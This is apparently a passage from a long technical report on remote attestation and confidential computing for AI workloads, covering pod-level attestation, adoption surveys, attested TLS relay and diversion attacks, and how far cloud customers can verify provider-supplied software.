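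Pod-level attestation adds the identity of the individual pod to the signed evidence. Yang and colleagues built a system that does this on TDX. They chose not to extend a register each time a pod starts, because a register can only accumulate measurements and can't remove a pod's measurement after the pod stops. With that approach, the verifier would need the complete history of every pod that had ever run on the server.

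Instead, they use a 64-byte field in the processor's report that software can fill in. When a pod requests attestation, a measured program in the VM identifies the calling pod through the kernel. It then hashes the pod's identifier together with a hash of its full description, including its images, commands and settings. The processor signs the result along with the registers. The verifier independently computes the expected hash and compares the two. To keep later pods from tampering with this process, the server permanently switches after set-up to rejecting every new pod that requests special rights.

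Sharing a VM saves memory. Yang and colleagues estimate that giving each pod its own VM uses about 2 gigabytes per pod, which limits a 64-gigabyte server to around 30 pods. The saving matters for a cluster with hundreds of small programs, but hardly at all for the hospital's model, which takes up at least one whole GPU because NVIDIA's architecture doesn't support splitting a GPU between VMs, and which runs on a server with far more memory. Pods in the same VM also share a kernel, so an attacker who escapes from one container may reach the others. Yang and colleagues add several layers of isolation to make this harder.

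Their claim that Confidential Containers attests only the VM's operating system, and not the container images, seems too strong. NVIDIA's process includes the container image and the container policy in the evidence, and Sadri Sinaki and colleagues explain that this policy can list the permitted images, commands and debug settings. However, Trustee currently shows only the policy's hash, so the hospital has to know which policy the hash represents and check that the policy is strict enough.

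### How many organisations use it

*Unlocking the Future of Data Security* (Bues, 2025) reports the survey behind the adoption figures that VentureBeat cites. IDC questioned 600 IT leaders in July 2025, and the survey was sponsored by the Confidential Computing Consortium, which promotes the technology. The respondents were managers or above at organisations with 500 to 10,000 employees, in 15 industries. All worked every week on specifying or developing systems for confidential or regulated data, so they were more likely than most managers to have a use for confidential computing.

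Confidential computing was in production at 18% of organisations and in pilots at 57%. Another 19% planned to deploy it within two years, and 6% had no active plans. Bues adds the first two groups together and writes that 75% of organisations are "already using" the technology, but three-quarters of those were still running pilots.

When asked about the main challenges or risks in adopting the technology, 84% named the validation of attestation, compared with 77.7% for the technology's niche status, 74.7% for a lack of skilled staff and 21.3% for lost performance. These answers describe expected difficulties as much as experienced ones. At least 66% of the sample named validation without having a production system, even if every organisation that had one also named it. The survey also doesn't separate the possible causes, such as certificates, reference values and policies.

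The state of the software makes the worry plausible. NVIDIA's guide to Confidential Containers refers readers to the open-source project's documentation for deploying a production attestation service. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* lists Red Hat's version of the stack, but that version's confidential GPU features are still a Technology Preview, which means Red Hat doesn't yet support them for production use.

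Only 13.7% of respondents cited enforcing policies around TEE deployment as a challenge. Bues thinks the figure could rise as more organisations deploy TEEs. It would be risky to treat the current figure as evidence that attested hardware reduces policy work.

### What a pass proves

If the hospital's server passes every check at nine o'clock, the hospital knows that genuine Intel and NVIDIA devices signed the evidence after the verifier asked for it, that the required protections were on, and that the VM started with software whose hashes the hospital had approved. This assumes that nobody has stolen the signing keys or broken the hardware's isolation.

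The hospital doesn't know whether the approved software has flaws. Before Wiz found the flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, a verifier with reference values for that toolkit would have accepted the vulnerable version, because its hash matched the one NVIDIA had published. NVIDIA says that Confidential Containers does not protect against vulnerabilities in the application.

A pass also doesn't show that the model behaves well. Attestation can help establish that a server is running the model the hospital approved, but a model that gives poor diagnoses will give the same poor diagnoses inside a TEE. Likewise, if an AI company's serving program copies patient records to an outside address, it will still do so when attested, unless something else blocks the connection. The hospital would have to read the code, or rely on someone who has, before approving its hash.

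The server's state may also have changed by ten o'clock. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the running program can take control of it in memory without changing any launch measurement. The hospital could send a new nonce and ask again, but the processor would sign the same launch values and the server would pass. Software can extend some registers after launch, but those registers record only what the software adds to them.

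To narrow this gap, Schambach and colleagues add a kernel module that hashes the application when it runs and before it gets its keys, which covers software that starts after the VM. Control-flow attestation goes further by recording the path a program takes through its code, so a verifier can detect departures from the permitted paths. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues show that their verifier can check these records, but Trustee doesn't support them.

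For now, an organisation still needs a monitoring program to detect attacks on a running model. A program on the host can't read the protected memory. Running it inside the confidential VM solves that, but makes it part of the trusted computing base, so every update to it adds another hash to approve.

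## Using attestation results in access decisions

The hospital's key broker uses an attestation result to decide whether to release a key. A zero-trust cluster makes many other access decisions. To read patient records, for example, the training program needs a certificate from SPIRE, which relies on the provider's operating system to identify the program. Attestation can replace the operating system's identification with evidence signed by the processor.

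### Certificates for attested programs

An ordinary certificate shows who a server is. As Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues (2026), in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*, point out, it gives no assurance about the software and hardware behind that name. An identity service can add this assurance by issuing certificates only to attested programs:

1. The training program creates a key pair inside its confidential VM, so the provider can't read the private key.
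2. The identity service sends a nonce. The VM hashes the nonce together with the public key and puts the result in the field of the processor's report that software can fill in.
3. A verifier appraises the reports from the processor and the GPU.
4. If they pass, the identity service signs a short-lived certificate for that public key.

The proxy beside the storage service then treats this certificate like any other, and its rules stay the same. However, SPIRE's host agent has to move off the host, because there it would hold the program's private key in memory that the provider can read.

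The second step ties the evidence to the key. Reddy (2026), introducing a proposal to the IETF, warns that checking the evidence and the key independently when issuing a certificate can let an attacker substitute a different key, so that the certificate covers a key the attested machine doesn't hold. In March 2025, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2025), in *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing*, were still asking the IETF's workload identity working group how TLS and attestation should fit together.

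### How long a pass should last

A service can ask a verifier to check the evidence each time a program connects, which RFC 9334 calls the background-check model. In the passport model, the program gets a signed result from the verifier in advance and shows it to each service. This is faster, but *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026) notes that a program can reuse a cached result for any number of connections while the freshness policy allows it. An attested certificate has the same weakness, so its lifetime limits how old the evidence behind it can be.

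If the hospital's certificates last an hour, a three-week training job needs 504 of them per VM. The identity service could require new evidence at every renewal. Schambach and colleagues measured an average of 1.16 seconds for this, so it would take less than ten minutes over the whole job, and the GPUs could keep working in the meantime.

Re-attestation mainly applies policy changes to jobs that are already running. Suppose NVIDIA discloses a flaw in the GPU firmware on the ninth day, and the hospital raises its minimum version. The next renewal fails, and within an hour the program loses access to storage. It also can't save a checkpoint, so the hospital could lose several hours of training. To avoid that, the hospital could let a job that fails re-attestation write one last checkpoint but read no more records, a rule the software-only cluster didn't need.

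Connections can stay open after their certificates expire. Sheffer and colleagues list several ways to repeat attestation on an open connection, and they also list reconnecting when fresh evidence is due. Reconnecting is enough for the storage service, where connections should be short anyway. It doesn't help with RDMA connections between GPUs, which don't use these certificates.

### Valid evidence from the wrong machine

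When a doctor sends a prompt to the hospital's model, the doctor's device must verify that the machine it has attested is the one that will decrypt the prompt. A valid certificate and valid attestation evidence aren't enough if they belong to different machines.

TLS 1.3 creates new encryption keys for each connection through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, and the server signs that exchange with a longer-lived private key to prove its identity. A processor's attestation evidence is a separate signed statement, so something has to bind it to the connection.

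*Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) described this problem, in which a compromised machine could claim another machine's properties. Its solution, RA-TLS, puts the evidence in the server's certificate and ties it to the server's TLS key. Protocols that combine TLS with evidence in this way are called attested TLS.

Attested TLS can fail in two ways:

| Attack | Property that fails | What the attacker needs |
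|---|---|---|
| Diversion | The client reaches the server it intended | Control of the network, and the attestation key of any one machine |
| Relay | The evidence comes from the machine at the other end of the connection | Control of the network, and the private TLS key of the genuine confidential VM |

In a diversion attack, the client connects to a compromised machine instead of the intended one. One compromised machine anywhere in the world is enough, so the attacker doesn't have to break into the hospital's provider. In a relay attack, the evidence is genuine and describes the right server, but the client's data goes to another machine. The requirement in the table comes from the IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), a draft that may still change.

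### What the formal analyses found

Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and his co-authors looked for both attacks with ProVerif, which analyses a mathematical model of a protocol. The model usually treats encryption as unbreakable and gives the attacker full control of the network. ProVerif tries to prove that a security property always holds, or to find a sequence of messages that violates it.

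*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, AsiaCCS 2026) reports diversion attacks on RA-TLS and on TLS-a, a draft IETF extension. Both protocols send attestation evidence in place of the server's ordinary certificate, so the client learns what the server is running but not whose server it is.

A related IETF draft says that diversion is possible when the evidence lacks a unique hardware identifier. Adding one creates a practical problem, because the hospital then needs a list of its provider's chips, and the obvious source is the provider.

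For the second study, accepted at the ESORICS 2026 conference, Sardar, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet started from a version of the protocol in which diversion was already fixed. They looked for relay attacks in intra-handshake attestation, where the server sends its evidence while the two sides are setting up the connection. They tested seven binding mechanisms, which differ in the values the evidence includes to tie it to the connection.

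The study distinguishes three levels of binding, according to which secret the evidence is tied to:

- **Level 1:** the shared secret from which both sides derive their keys.
- **Level 2:** the handshake key, which encrypts the rest of the set-up.
- **Level 3:** the application key, which encrypts the data sent afterwards.

The doctor's prompt needs level 3, since the application key is the one that encrypts it. Sardar (2026), in *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful*, reports these results:

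| Values included in the evidence | Where it is used | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing, a protected AI service | None |
| Client's attestation nonce | No known product | None |
| Early exporter, a value derived from the client's first message | No known product | 1 |
| Server's public key | No known product | None |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No known product | 1 |
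| Attestation nonce and public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype | None |
| Attestation nonce, early exporter and public key | An earlier version of TLS-a | 1 |

All seven mechanisms are vulnerable to relay. Sardar and his co-authors designed a mechanism that reaches level 2, but they conclude that intra-handshake attestation alone may be unable to reach level 3. This is because the evidence can't include the application key, which depends on messages that the server sends after the evidence.

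### How serious the relay flaw is

The relay result depends on the assumption that the VM's private TLS key has leaked. If the key never leaves the TEE, only the attested VM can sign the handshake, and tying the evidence to that key is much more useful. Sheffer and colleagues propose a newer intra-handshake design and say its security depends critically on how this key is created and protected.

A TEE's key can leak without a general break that would also let an attacker extract the prompts. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) cites a fault in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success. A TLS key generated from such numbers might be guessable. The processor would still sign valid evidence, because it doesn't check how the VM made the key.

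A stolen key can also do more harm than a single theft of data. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, show that if the attestation evidence endorses a reusable key that also identifies the service, an attacker who steals that key can impersonate the service on ordinary equipment. The attacker can continue until the key or the evidence is no longer accepted. If the evidence instead covers the fresh key material of one connection, stealing the long-term key doesn't give the attacker that material.

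Gu and colleagues show that an attacker with the service's long-term key can still get around that protection by using another protected environment, if the client's policy accepts that environment and the attacker can read data from it. A client that accepts any genuine confidential VM is therefore much more exposed than one that accepts only approved software.

The relay flaw is registered as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. Sardar and colleagues first reported it to a vendor in October 2025, and Cocos AI published an advisory in March 2026. In July, the Confidential Computing Consortium's project archived its prototype, the TLS-a draft was withdrawn, and Edgeless Systems published an advisory. In September, Privasys, another affected vendor, moved attestation after the handshake in two of its TLS libraries.

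According to Sardar and colleagues, Contrast and Meta's system were still vulnerable in September, even though Meta had updated its specification. Sardar says in a talk, also titled *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, that the security firm Trail of Bits missed the relay attacks in its extensive review of Meta's system. He and his colleagues have published their formal models but no exploit code, and say they took no real data from any system.

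Sardar and colleagues count 14 published vulnerability records, but three describe the same Cocos AI flaw, and the most severe concerns a different kind of error in Contrast. They also compare the score of 7.5 with scores of 2.5 to 5.9 for several attacks on protected processors, and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. But severity scores fall when an attack requires physical access or high privileges, and two of the attacks on their list have no score, so the comparison doesn't show that the hardware is more secure than the protocol.

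### Attestation after the handshake

Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the TLS handshake finishes, when the application key exists. Slides for an IETF meeting in March 2026 describe the exchange. The client and server set up an ordinary TLS connection, and the client then requests attestation evidence. The server sends it in a message authenticated with a value derived from the connection's keys.

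They expect this design to reach level 3, but its formal analysis was still under way when Sardar described the design in his talk. Sardar also co-authored the proposal, so he has a stake in the outcome. His argument that the design is simpler doesn't depend on that analysis. A long connection needs a way to repeat attestation anyway, and a client can use the same method for the first check as soon as the handshake ends.

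Sheffer and colleagues see advantages in attesting during the handshake. Both sides know each other's identity and security state as soon as the connection opens, and applications don't need to change. With attestation after the handshake, an application could send a prompt before the check finishes.

Gu and colleagues built TLSLatch to close that gap. It holds the client's outgoing traffic until it verifies that the server's fresh key material came from the protected VM, then lets the ordinary TLS connection continue. It requires no changes to the application or its TLS library. In their tests on a Hygon processor, small requests took 57–66% less time than with a gateway that runs one encrypted connection inside another.

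Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that headlines about a broken "core trust mechanism" were exaggerated. The researchers broke a method of binding evidence to a connection, but the processors' isolation and signed evidence still work as designed. This is a fair description of the relay result, but diversion is harder to separate from the hardware because it starts with an attestation key taken from a compromised machine.

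Van Lare, who works for the confidential-computing software vendor Anjuna, recommends the company's approach. A machine receives a shared secret only after it passes attestation, and it uses the secret to set up private connections. This resembles the hospital's key broker and suits two servers that can both attest, but it is less suitable for a doctor's browser, which has no TEE. It also assumes that the shared secret stays inside the attested machines, although the relay research started from the question of what happens when a secret leaks.

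There is no agreed standard yet, but the IETF has set up a working group called SEAT to define how attestation should work with TLS. Its charter, on the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* page, requires the protocol to allow fresh evidence for each connection and forbids changes to TLS's existing messages or key derivation. It also calls for formal analysis while the specification is being written, so that researchers can find flaws before companies adopt the protocol.

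By October 2026, SEAT had adopted only a document on use cases. The two competing protocols, one attesting during the handshake and the other after it, were still listed in IETF records as individual proposals, and both had new versions in September. Few people seem to have studied them closely. At a meeting in March with 50 participants, seven said they had read the latest version of the intra-handshake proposal and 19 said they had not, according to the minutes in IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting*.

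Until SEAT chooses an approach, a customer has to ask each vendor when attestation happens and which key the evidence is tied to. Sheffer and colleagues advise most applications to require an ordinary certificate as well as attestation evidence, which at least gives the client a second check on whose server it has reached.

### Which agents remain

VentureBeat suggested that attested hardware could spare enterprises the agents of software-only enforcement. For the hospital's cluster, the change would look like this:

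| Software | After the move to attested hardware |
|---|---|
| Host agent that looks for tampering with the provider's host | The customer no longer needs it to keep its memory private; the provider still needs it to protect the host |
| Identity agent | Moves into the confidential VM |
| Proxies that check connections and requests | Stay, but must decrypt traffic inside the VM |
| Network filters outside the VM | Stay, to keep tenants apart |
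| Agent that records files and processes | Moves into the VM |
| Login gateway for administrators | Stays |
| Attestation Agent and Confidential Data Hub | New, inside the VM |
| Verifier and key broker | New, outside the provider's control |

The customer can drop only the agent that monitored the provider's host on its behalf. This is a benefit because an attacker who gains root access to the host can switch off a host agent but can't read the confidential VM's memory unless the hardware's isolation fails. The login gateway also matters less for confidentiality, since an administrator with approved access to the host faces the same barrier.

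The other agents do work that a TEE can't, such as checking whether a program should open a certain file or contact a certain address. Moving them into the VM protects them from the provider, but they still use processor time there. The number of agents may well rise, because the VM also needs software to collect evidence and fetch keys.

### Which policies remain

Attestation identifies a workload but does not determine what it may read. The hospital's training and billing programs could both run approved software and pass every check. A separate rule still has to grant the training program access to the patient records and deny it to the billing program.

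A cluster with 200 services needs about 680 connection policies at the rate Mostafaei and Van Liempd found. Attestation removes none of these policies, but it makes some more dependable, because a rule that names the training program can rely on a measurement of the program's software rather than on the host's report of it.

Attestation may not distinguish between two workloads. If 20 projects use the same container image for training, they all have the same image hash. A key-release rule based only on that hash would let any of the 20 fetch the hospital's key. To prevent this, the hospital can include a project name in the measured configuration. The name is then much harder to forge than an ordinary label, but each project needs its own approved value.

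The new checks also require rules of their own:

- reference values for the firmware, kernel, file system and container images;
- minimum firmware versions, with a deadline for each upgrade;
- rules that decide which attested program may receive which key;
- container policies that limit the commands an administrator can run;
- a maximum age for evidence, and instructions for jobs that fail a later check.

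With one container image per service, 200 services need at least 200 approved hashes, and the mixed fleet described earlier adds another 12. Software can calculate these hashes whenever developers build a new version, so they take much less work than 212 handwritten rules. Someone still has to approve each change and remove old hashes.

Automatically generated policies can also contain errors. Contrast generates container policies for its users, and in August 2026 Edgeless Systems disclosed that these policies didn't detect every substituted image. Sardar and colleagues list the flaw with a severity of 9.0–10.0. A flawed policy could still have passed attestation because its hash would have matched.

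VentureBeat's claim is therefore wrong about policies, because the existing access rules remain necessary and attestation adds a second set. It is right only about agents that protected customers from the host. A company might still save work by replacing a complicated set of host controls with one standard VM image, but it would have to measure that saving in its own cluster.

### What the monitoring tools can no longer see

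Zero trust calls for as much monitoring as possible, while a confidential VM hides its work from the machine's operator. These goals conflict most when the provider is responsible for security monitoring.

Even an ordinary VM hides some activity from the host. It has its own kernel, so an eBPF filter in the host's kernel doesn't detect which files the VM's programs open. The provider can still inspect an ordinary VM's memory through the hypervisor to look for malicious code, but a confidential VM prevents that too. With a confidential VM, the provider can observe only outside information, such as the addresses the VM contacts, how much data it sends, how much power it uses, and basic readings of the GPU's health.

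The provider also has reasons to distrust a tenant. A tenant could use a confidential VM to attack other systems or run software that the provider forbids, and the memory protection would hide the program. The provider could block suspicious connections or stop the VM, but it would have less evidence of what had happened.

The customer also loses some information. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's profiling tool, Nsight Systems, still runs in confidential mode but turns off tracing of GPU programs, because a profiler could leak protected data. Confidential mode also restricts the GPU's fine-grained timers, since precise timings can reveal secrets. One standard timing function can return negative values. Engineers can still trace the system calls through which a program sends commands to the GPU, but these calls show little about what the GPU does with the commands.

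Asad and Grunseid had to turn on the GPU's debug mode to time individual commands. The hospital's policy rejects any machine in debug mode, so its engineers can't profile the production system this way. They would need a separate test machine with artificial patient records and no access to the production keys. A problem that appears only with real data would be much harder to investigate.

If the hospital runs its own security agent inside the VM, attestation can show that the VM started with the approved agent, but not that the agent is still running. The hospital also has to choose where the logs go. File names and error messages can contain patient details, so sending them to the provider's logging service could reveal some of the data the confidential VM is supposed to protect.

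## What the cloud provider still controls in a confidential service

A confidential VM keeps the provider's hypervisor out of the hospital's memory. But the provider usually supplies some of the software that runs inside the VM, where memory encryption doesn't protect against it. The hospital therefore needs to know who wrote each layer, whether the attestation evidence covers it, and whether anyone outside the provider can inspect it.

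### From the firmware to the provider's tools

In a rented confidential VM, the firmware runs first and starts the bootloader. The bootloader loads the kernel, and the kernel opens the file system that holds the hospital's programs. Each layer can tamper with whatever starts after it, so a trustworthy kernel offers little protection if the firmware is malicious.

Cloud providers usually add a virtual trusted platform module (TPM). A TPM is a security chip that stores keys and records measurements of boot software. A virtual TPM imitates the chip using software that the provider writes and runs.

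Studies of Amazon, Microsoft and Google from 2024 and 2025 found roughly this arrangement:

| Layer | Usual supplier | Does the evidence cover it? | Can the customer inspect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VM firmware | Provider | Yes, the processor measures it at launch | Amazon publishes the source; Microsoft and Google did not |
| Virtual TPM | Provider | On Azure, as part of a closed layer inside the VM; on Amazon and Google it runs outside the VM | No |
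| Bootloader and kernel | Provider's standard image, or the customer | Only through the virtual TPM or, on Intel TDX, through the firmware | Linux, yes; an image the provider has altered, no |
| File system and programs | Customer, often starting from a provider's image | Only if the customer extends the measurements this far | The customer's own programs, yes |
| Set-up tools | Often the provider | Together with the file system, but not the commands they receive later | Varies |

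A cloud provider can change a confidential VM through the tools that set it up. Scopelliti, Baumann and Mühlberg's *Understanding Trust Relationships in Cloud-Based Confidential Computing* gives cloud-init and Microsoft's Azure Linux VM Agent as examples. These programs configure a new VM and can install packages or change which SSH identities it trusts. Even if the hospital measures the tool, the provider can send it a harmful command after the VM has started. The hospital can check the configuration files before the tool runs them, or remove the tool. ANSSI warns that a customer who removes it may lose some remote administration features, such as automatic configuration on first boot.

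### How far up the chain a customer can check

Scopelliti and colleagues define five attestation levels, each of which includes the checks below it:

| Level | What the customer has verified |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | The VM runs in a genuine, up-to-date TEE |
| 2 | The firmware is the expected one |
| 3 | So are the bootloader, the kernel and its start-up settings |
| 4 | So are the operating system and applications |

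A study tested confidential VMs with AMD SEV-SNP at Amazon, Google and Microsoft on 26 March 2024. A customer who trusted the provider's software and measurements could reach level 4 at all three. Without that trust, a customer needs source code for each layer and a reproducible build, and could reach only level 2 at Amazon, level 1 at Google and level 0 at Microsoft.

Amazon did best because Scopelliti and colleagues could rebuild its firmware from source and reproduce the hash that the processor had signed. Google's VMs could fetch fresh evidence from AMD's processor, but their firmware was closed-source. Microsoft's VMs provided only a report that Azure had requested at startup and stored in the virtual TPM. Customers couldn't include a nonce in that report, so they couldn't tell it from a replayed older one.

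Amazon's lead is smaller than it appears from the numbers. Suppose the hospital checks a VM up to level 2, and the VM then loads a malicious operating system. That system can request a report that includes the hash of an attacker's public key. The processor signs the report and the firmware measurement is correct, so the hospital opens an encrypted connection to the attacker, who can keep the matching private key on an ordinary computer outside any TEE. Scopelliti and colleagues conclude that, in this case, the customer is no safer in practice than without attestation.

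### Five services compared

A year later, Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, examined more services in greater detail. They chose three providers by market share and compared four kinds of confidential VM and one container service. For each, they asked how the customer can identify its own VM, what the evidence measures, and which components and companies the customer has to trust. They assumed the hardware works as designed and the provider may be hostile. They left out Amazon's Nitro Enclaves because Amazon is both the hardware vendor and the cloud provider.

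| Service | What the customer can check | What it has to take from the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, AMD processors | The firmware, against its source code | The operating system image, which a closed Amazon tool modifies before launch |
| Microsoft, AMD processors | A stored report, and later measurements from the virtual TPM | The firmware and a closed layer between the VM and the processor |
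| Microsoft, containers on AMD processors | A fresh report with the hash of the container policy | The closed system that enforces the policy |
| Google, AMD processors | A fresh report, with firmware that matches Google's own value | The firmware, and the operating system that no independent measurement covers |
| Google, Intel processors | The same, plus measurements of the kernel and boot settings | The firmware, which records those measurements |

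Customers of all five services still had to trust the provider. A measurement may also prove less than it appears to. In the container service, the signed report includes the hash of the customer's container policy, so the hospital can confirm that Microsoft loaded its policy. But the program that enforces the policy is closed-source, so the hospital can't confirm that the program obeys it.

Amazon has a similar gap. Its customers can use secure boot, which makes the VM refuse boot software without an approved signature, and can choose which signatures to approve. When Eisoldt and colleagues changed the secure boot setting, they saw no change in the launch measurement, so the evidence doesn't show whether secure boot is on.

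The study suggests several possible reasons for these gaps but doesn't test them. Laws such as the US CLOUD Act can compel a provider to hand over customer data. Customers may lack the means to supply their own firmware. Companies that pool their data often worry more about one another than about the provider.

An administrator can read an ordinary VM's memory at any time, whereas on these services, even with such gaps, the provider would have to plant altered software in the VM or break the hardware's isolation. The study therefore goes too far in its strictest passage, which says the gaps make these services "superfluous" because the services are meant to exclude the provider. Scopelliti and colleagues found similar gaps and still recommend confidential VMs as an extra layer of defence for customers who trust their provider.

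### A test with GPUs on Google Cloud

Neither comparison included GPUs. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a report by the security company CENSUS, describes a test of early-access Google machines with Intel TDX and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. CENSUS built its own Ubuntu image, calculated the measurements the image should produce, and compared them with the signed evidence. Several registers matched exactly, which shows that a customer can predict the measurements for much of its own boot chain.

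The firmware was harder to verify because Google didn't provide its source code. Google provides a tool that lets customers check the firmware's measurement, and the values matched, but a customer could confirm only that the firmware was Google's, not what it does. CENSUS also rebuilt Intel's quoting enclave from source and got the published hash, but found no way to do the same for the TDX module that isolates the VM.

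Intel's service for checking the processor and GPU together didn't yet work on Google Cloud, so CENSUS linked the two checks manually. The server put the hash of its TLS certificate into the processor's evidence. The client verified that evidence, then required the same certificate when requesting the GPU's evidence.

The GPU's report covered the firmware running on the GPU but not the VM's driver, which sets up the encrypted session between the VM and the GPU. According to CENSUS, a malicious driver could tamper with that session. The hospital can rule this out only by using the processor's evidence to verify the VM's kernel and file system. A gap in the VM's boot chain therefore weakens the GPU's protection even when the GPU's own report shows no problems.

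### What has changed since

The situation was much the same by the end of 2025. *Security Considerations for Confidential Computing*, a slide deck from July (Sardar, 2025), lists the same differences between the providers: only Amazon had open firmware, only Microsoft kept the virtual TPM inside the VM, and only Microsoft withheld direct access to the evidence. In October, ANSSI wrote that no cloud offering of confidential VMs allowed customers to audit the full boot chain. It added that customers can already close the gaps on bare-metal servers, but only with expert engineering.

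*A Cloudy View on Trust Relationships of CVMs* (Eisoldt, Galanou and colleagues, 2026) is the refereed version of the five-service study and keeps its main conclusion. The abstract now says that "major cloud providers" retain control over critical parts of the software, whereas the 2025 version said "all major cloud providers".

Google has announced the most since then. Lugani and Narjala (2026) report in *Verifiable, private AI* that customers of Confidential Space, Google's service for joint work on private data, can now use an Intel service to verify attestation evidence. Confidential Space also supports Hopper GPUs. Google is previewing confidential VMs with Blackwell RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, but describes their processors as using AMD SEV. If that means the original SEV and not the newer SEV-SNP, the VMs lack SEV-SNP's protection against memory tampering, so customers should ask which one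 they would get.

None of these announcements opens the VM firmware to ordinary customers. Scopelliti and colleagues thought Google's firmware tool might raise it to level 2, but their definition of that level requires source code, which CENSUS still couldn't get a year later.

The findings on Amazon and Microsoft are older and may be out of date. Microsoft was developing OpenHCL, an open-source version of its closed layer, but its confidential VMs didn't use it when Eisoldt and colleagues examined them. Customers should ask Microsoft whether the VMs use OpenHCL now, and whether customers can rebuild the exact version their VMs run. They should ask Amazon how to measure the operating system without relying on a virtual TPM in Amazon's hypervisor.

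### Who runs the verifier and holds the key

Even complete evidence is of little use if the provider both judges it and holds the hospital's decryption key:

| Who runs the verifier | Who runs the key service | How a dishonest provider could get the key |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Provider | Take it |
| Independent company | Provider | Ignore the verifier and take it |
| Provider | Hospital | Issue a false pass |
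| Independent company or hospital | Hospital | Get altered software past the reference values, or break the hardware |

Microsoft runs its verifier, Microsoft Azure Attestation, inside an Intel enclave, so customers can attest the verifier itself. But Eisoldt and colleagues note that its code is closed and that customers can compare its hash only with a value from Microsoft. Attesting the verifier therefore shows that it is running the program Microsoft approved, but not what that program does.

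Intel Trust Authority, now available in Confidential Space, lets Intel instead of the cloud provider decide whether attestation evidence is valid. Customers on a TDX machine already trust Intel's processor, so they don't have to trust another company, but they do depend on another service that can fail. CENSUS found a bug in the service during testing and reported it to Intel. It advises customers to check the signature on Intel's verdict and compare the verdict's contents with the original evidence, because otherwise they are trusting a web service and not the hardware.

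DigiCert, a company that issues certificates for websites, offers another outside check. Help Net Security's *DigiCert brings independent trust validation to confidential computing environments* describes a service for attesting workloads and machines in Google Cloud, developed with Google over a year and announced in June 2026. The announcement doesn't list the layers DigiCert measures or say whether its staff can read Google's firmware, so customers can't yet tell how much DigiCert's attestation adds.

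An outside verifier can stop the provider from faking a verdict, but as Scopelliti and colleagues explain, any such service receives the same evidence as anyone else. If the evidence contains a hash of closed firmware, the verifier can only compare that hash with a value from the provider. An outside company could inspect the code in private and vouch for it, but the customer would then have to trust that company.

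The hospital can also run its own verifier, as CENSUS did with open-source tools. This takes more work, but the hospital no longer has to rely on an outside party's verdict. It still relies on Intel's certificates. CENSUS points out that Intel's certification service can derive the private key that certifies each machine's evidence, so Intel could technically sign false evidence, though CENSUS considers this unlikely.

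Many customers lose these benefits by keeping their keys in the provider's key management service. ANSSI explains that "bring your own key" products don't solve this because the provider still handles the key after the customer uploads it. A hardware security module, a sealed device for storing keys, could in theory check a VM's evidence before releasing a key, but ANSSI knew of none that did so in October 2025.

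The hospital could avoid a key service by creating the disk key inside the VM and locking it to the virtual TPM. The VM can then restart without contacting anyone, but CENSUS notes that nobody outside the VM can revoke the key if an attacker takes it over. If the provider runs the virtual TPM outside the VM, the hospital must also trust the provider with the key again.

### Matching a hash to published code

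A reproducible build lets outsiders check that published code produces the hash in the attestation evidence. But they learn only what that version does. A dishonest operator could still run a different version for one targeted user and send the matching reference value only to that user's device.

A transparency log makes it much harder for the operator to secretly attack one user with altered software. The log is a public list of software hashes, and the operator can add entries but can't remove them unnoticed. The user's device sends data to a server only if the hash in the server's attestation evidence is on the list, so the operator would have to publish the altered software's hash to carry out the attack.

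The device can check that an entry is on the list without downloading the whole list. A typical log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until a single root hash is left. For each proof, the log supplies the neighbouring hash at each step, and the device recomputes the root. Each step halves the number of hashes, so a proof for a log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes.

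The log's operator could still show one user a different list with a different root. Independent parties can catch this by comparing the signed roots that different users receive, which is one reason to let an outside company run the log.

How much a log entry reveals depends on what the operator publishes with it. A hash alone shows that users are getting the same software. If the operator also publishes the compiled program, researchers can reverse-engineer it, but this is slow. If the operator publishes source code with a reproducible build, they can read the code and confirm that the servers are running software built from it. In each case, somebody still has to check for a bad version, and the log can only help expose it, not block it.

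### Apple, Meta and Google

Three large companies have built AI services for phones around these ideas. In each, the user's device sends a request to a protected server, which is supposed to answer without letting the operator read the request.

| | Apple Private Cloud Compute, on Google Cloud | Meta Private Processing | Google Private AI Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Owners of Apple devices | WhatsApp users | Users of AI features on phones |
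| Who runs the servers | Google | Meta | Google |
| AI chips | NVIDIA GPUs | NVIDIA GPUs | Google's TPUs |
| Public record | Published binaries and a ledger of the hardware | A log of VM images and prompt hashes, kept by Cloudflare | A published ledger, with more promised |

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 on its own chips and committed to listing the measurements of its production software in a public log. In June 2026, it extended the service to Google's data centres. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish all the binaries and to give security researchers access to live servers in a research mode.

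The expansion addresses several of the gaps in ordinary confidential VMs. Apple doesn't rely on the TEE alone to stop attacks from the host, so it treats the host's software as part of the trusted computing base and applies the same transparency rules to it. A ledger records every Google machine in the service, so a compromised server elsewhere can't simply pose as one of them. For the components most useful to an attacker, the software attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors.

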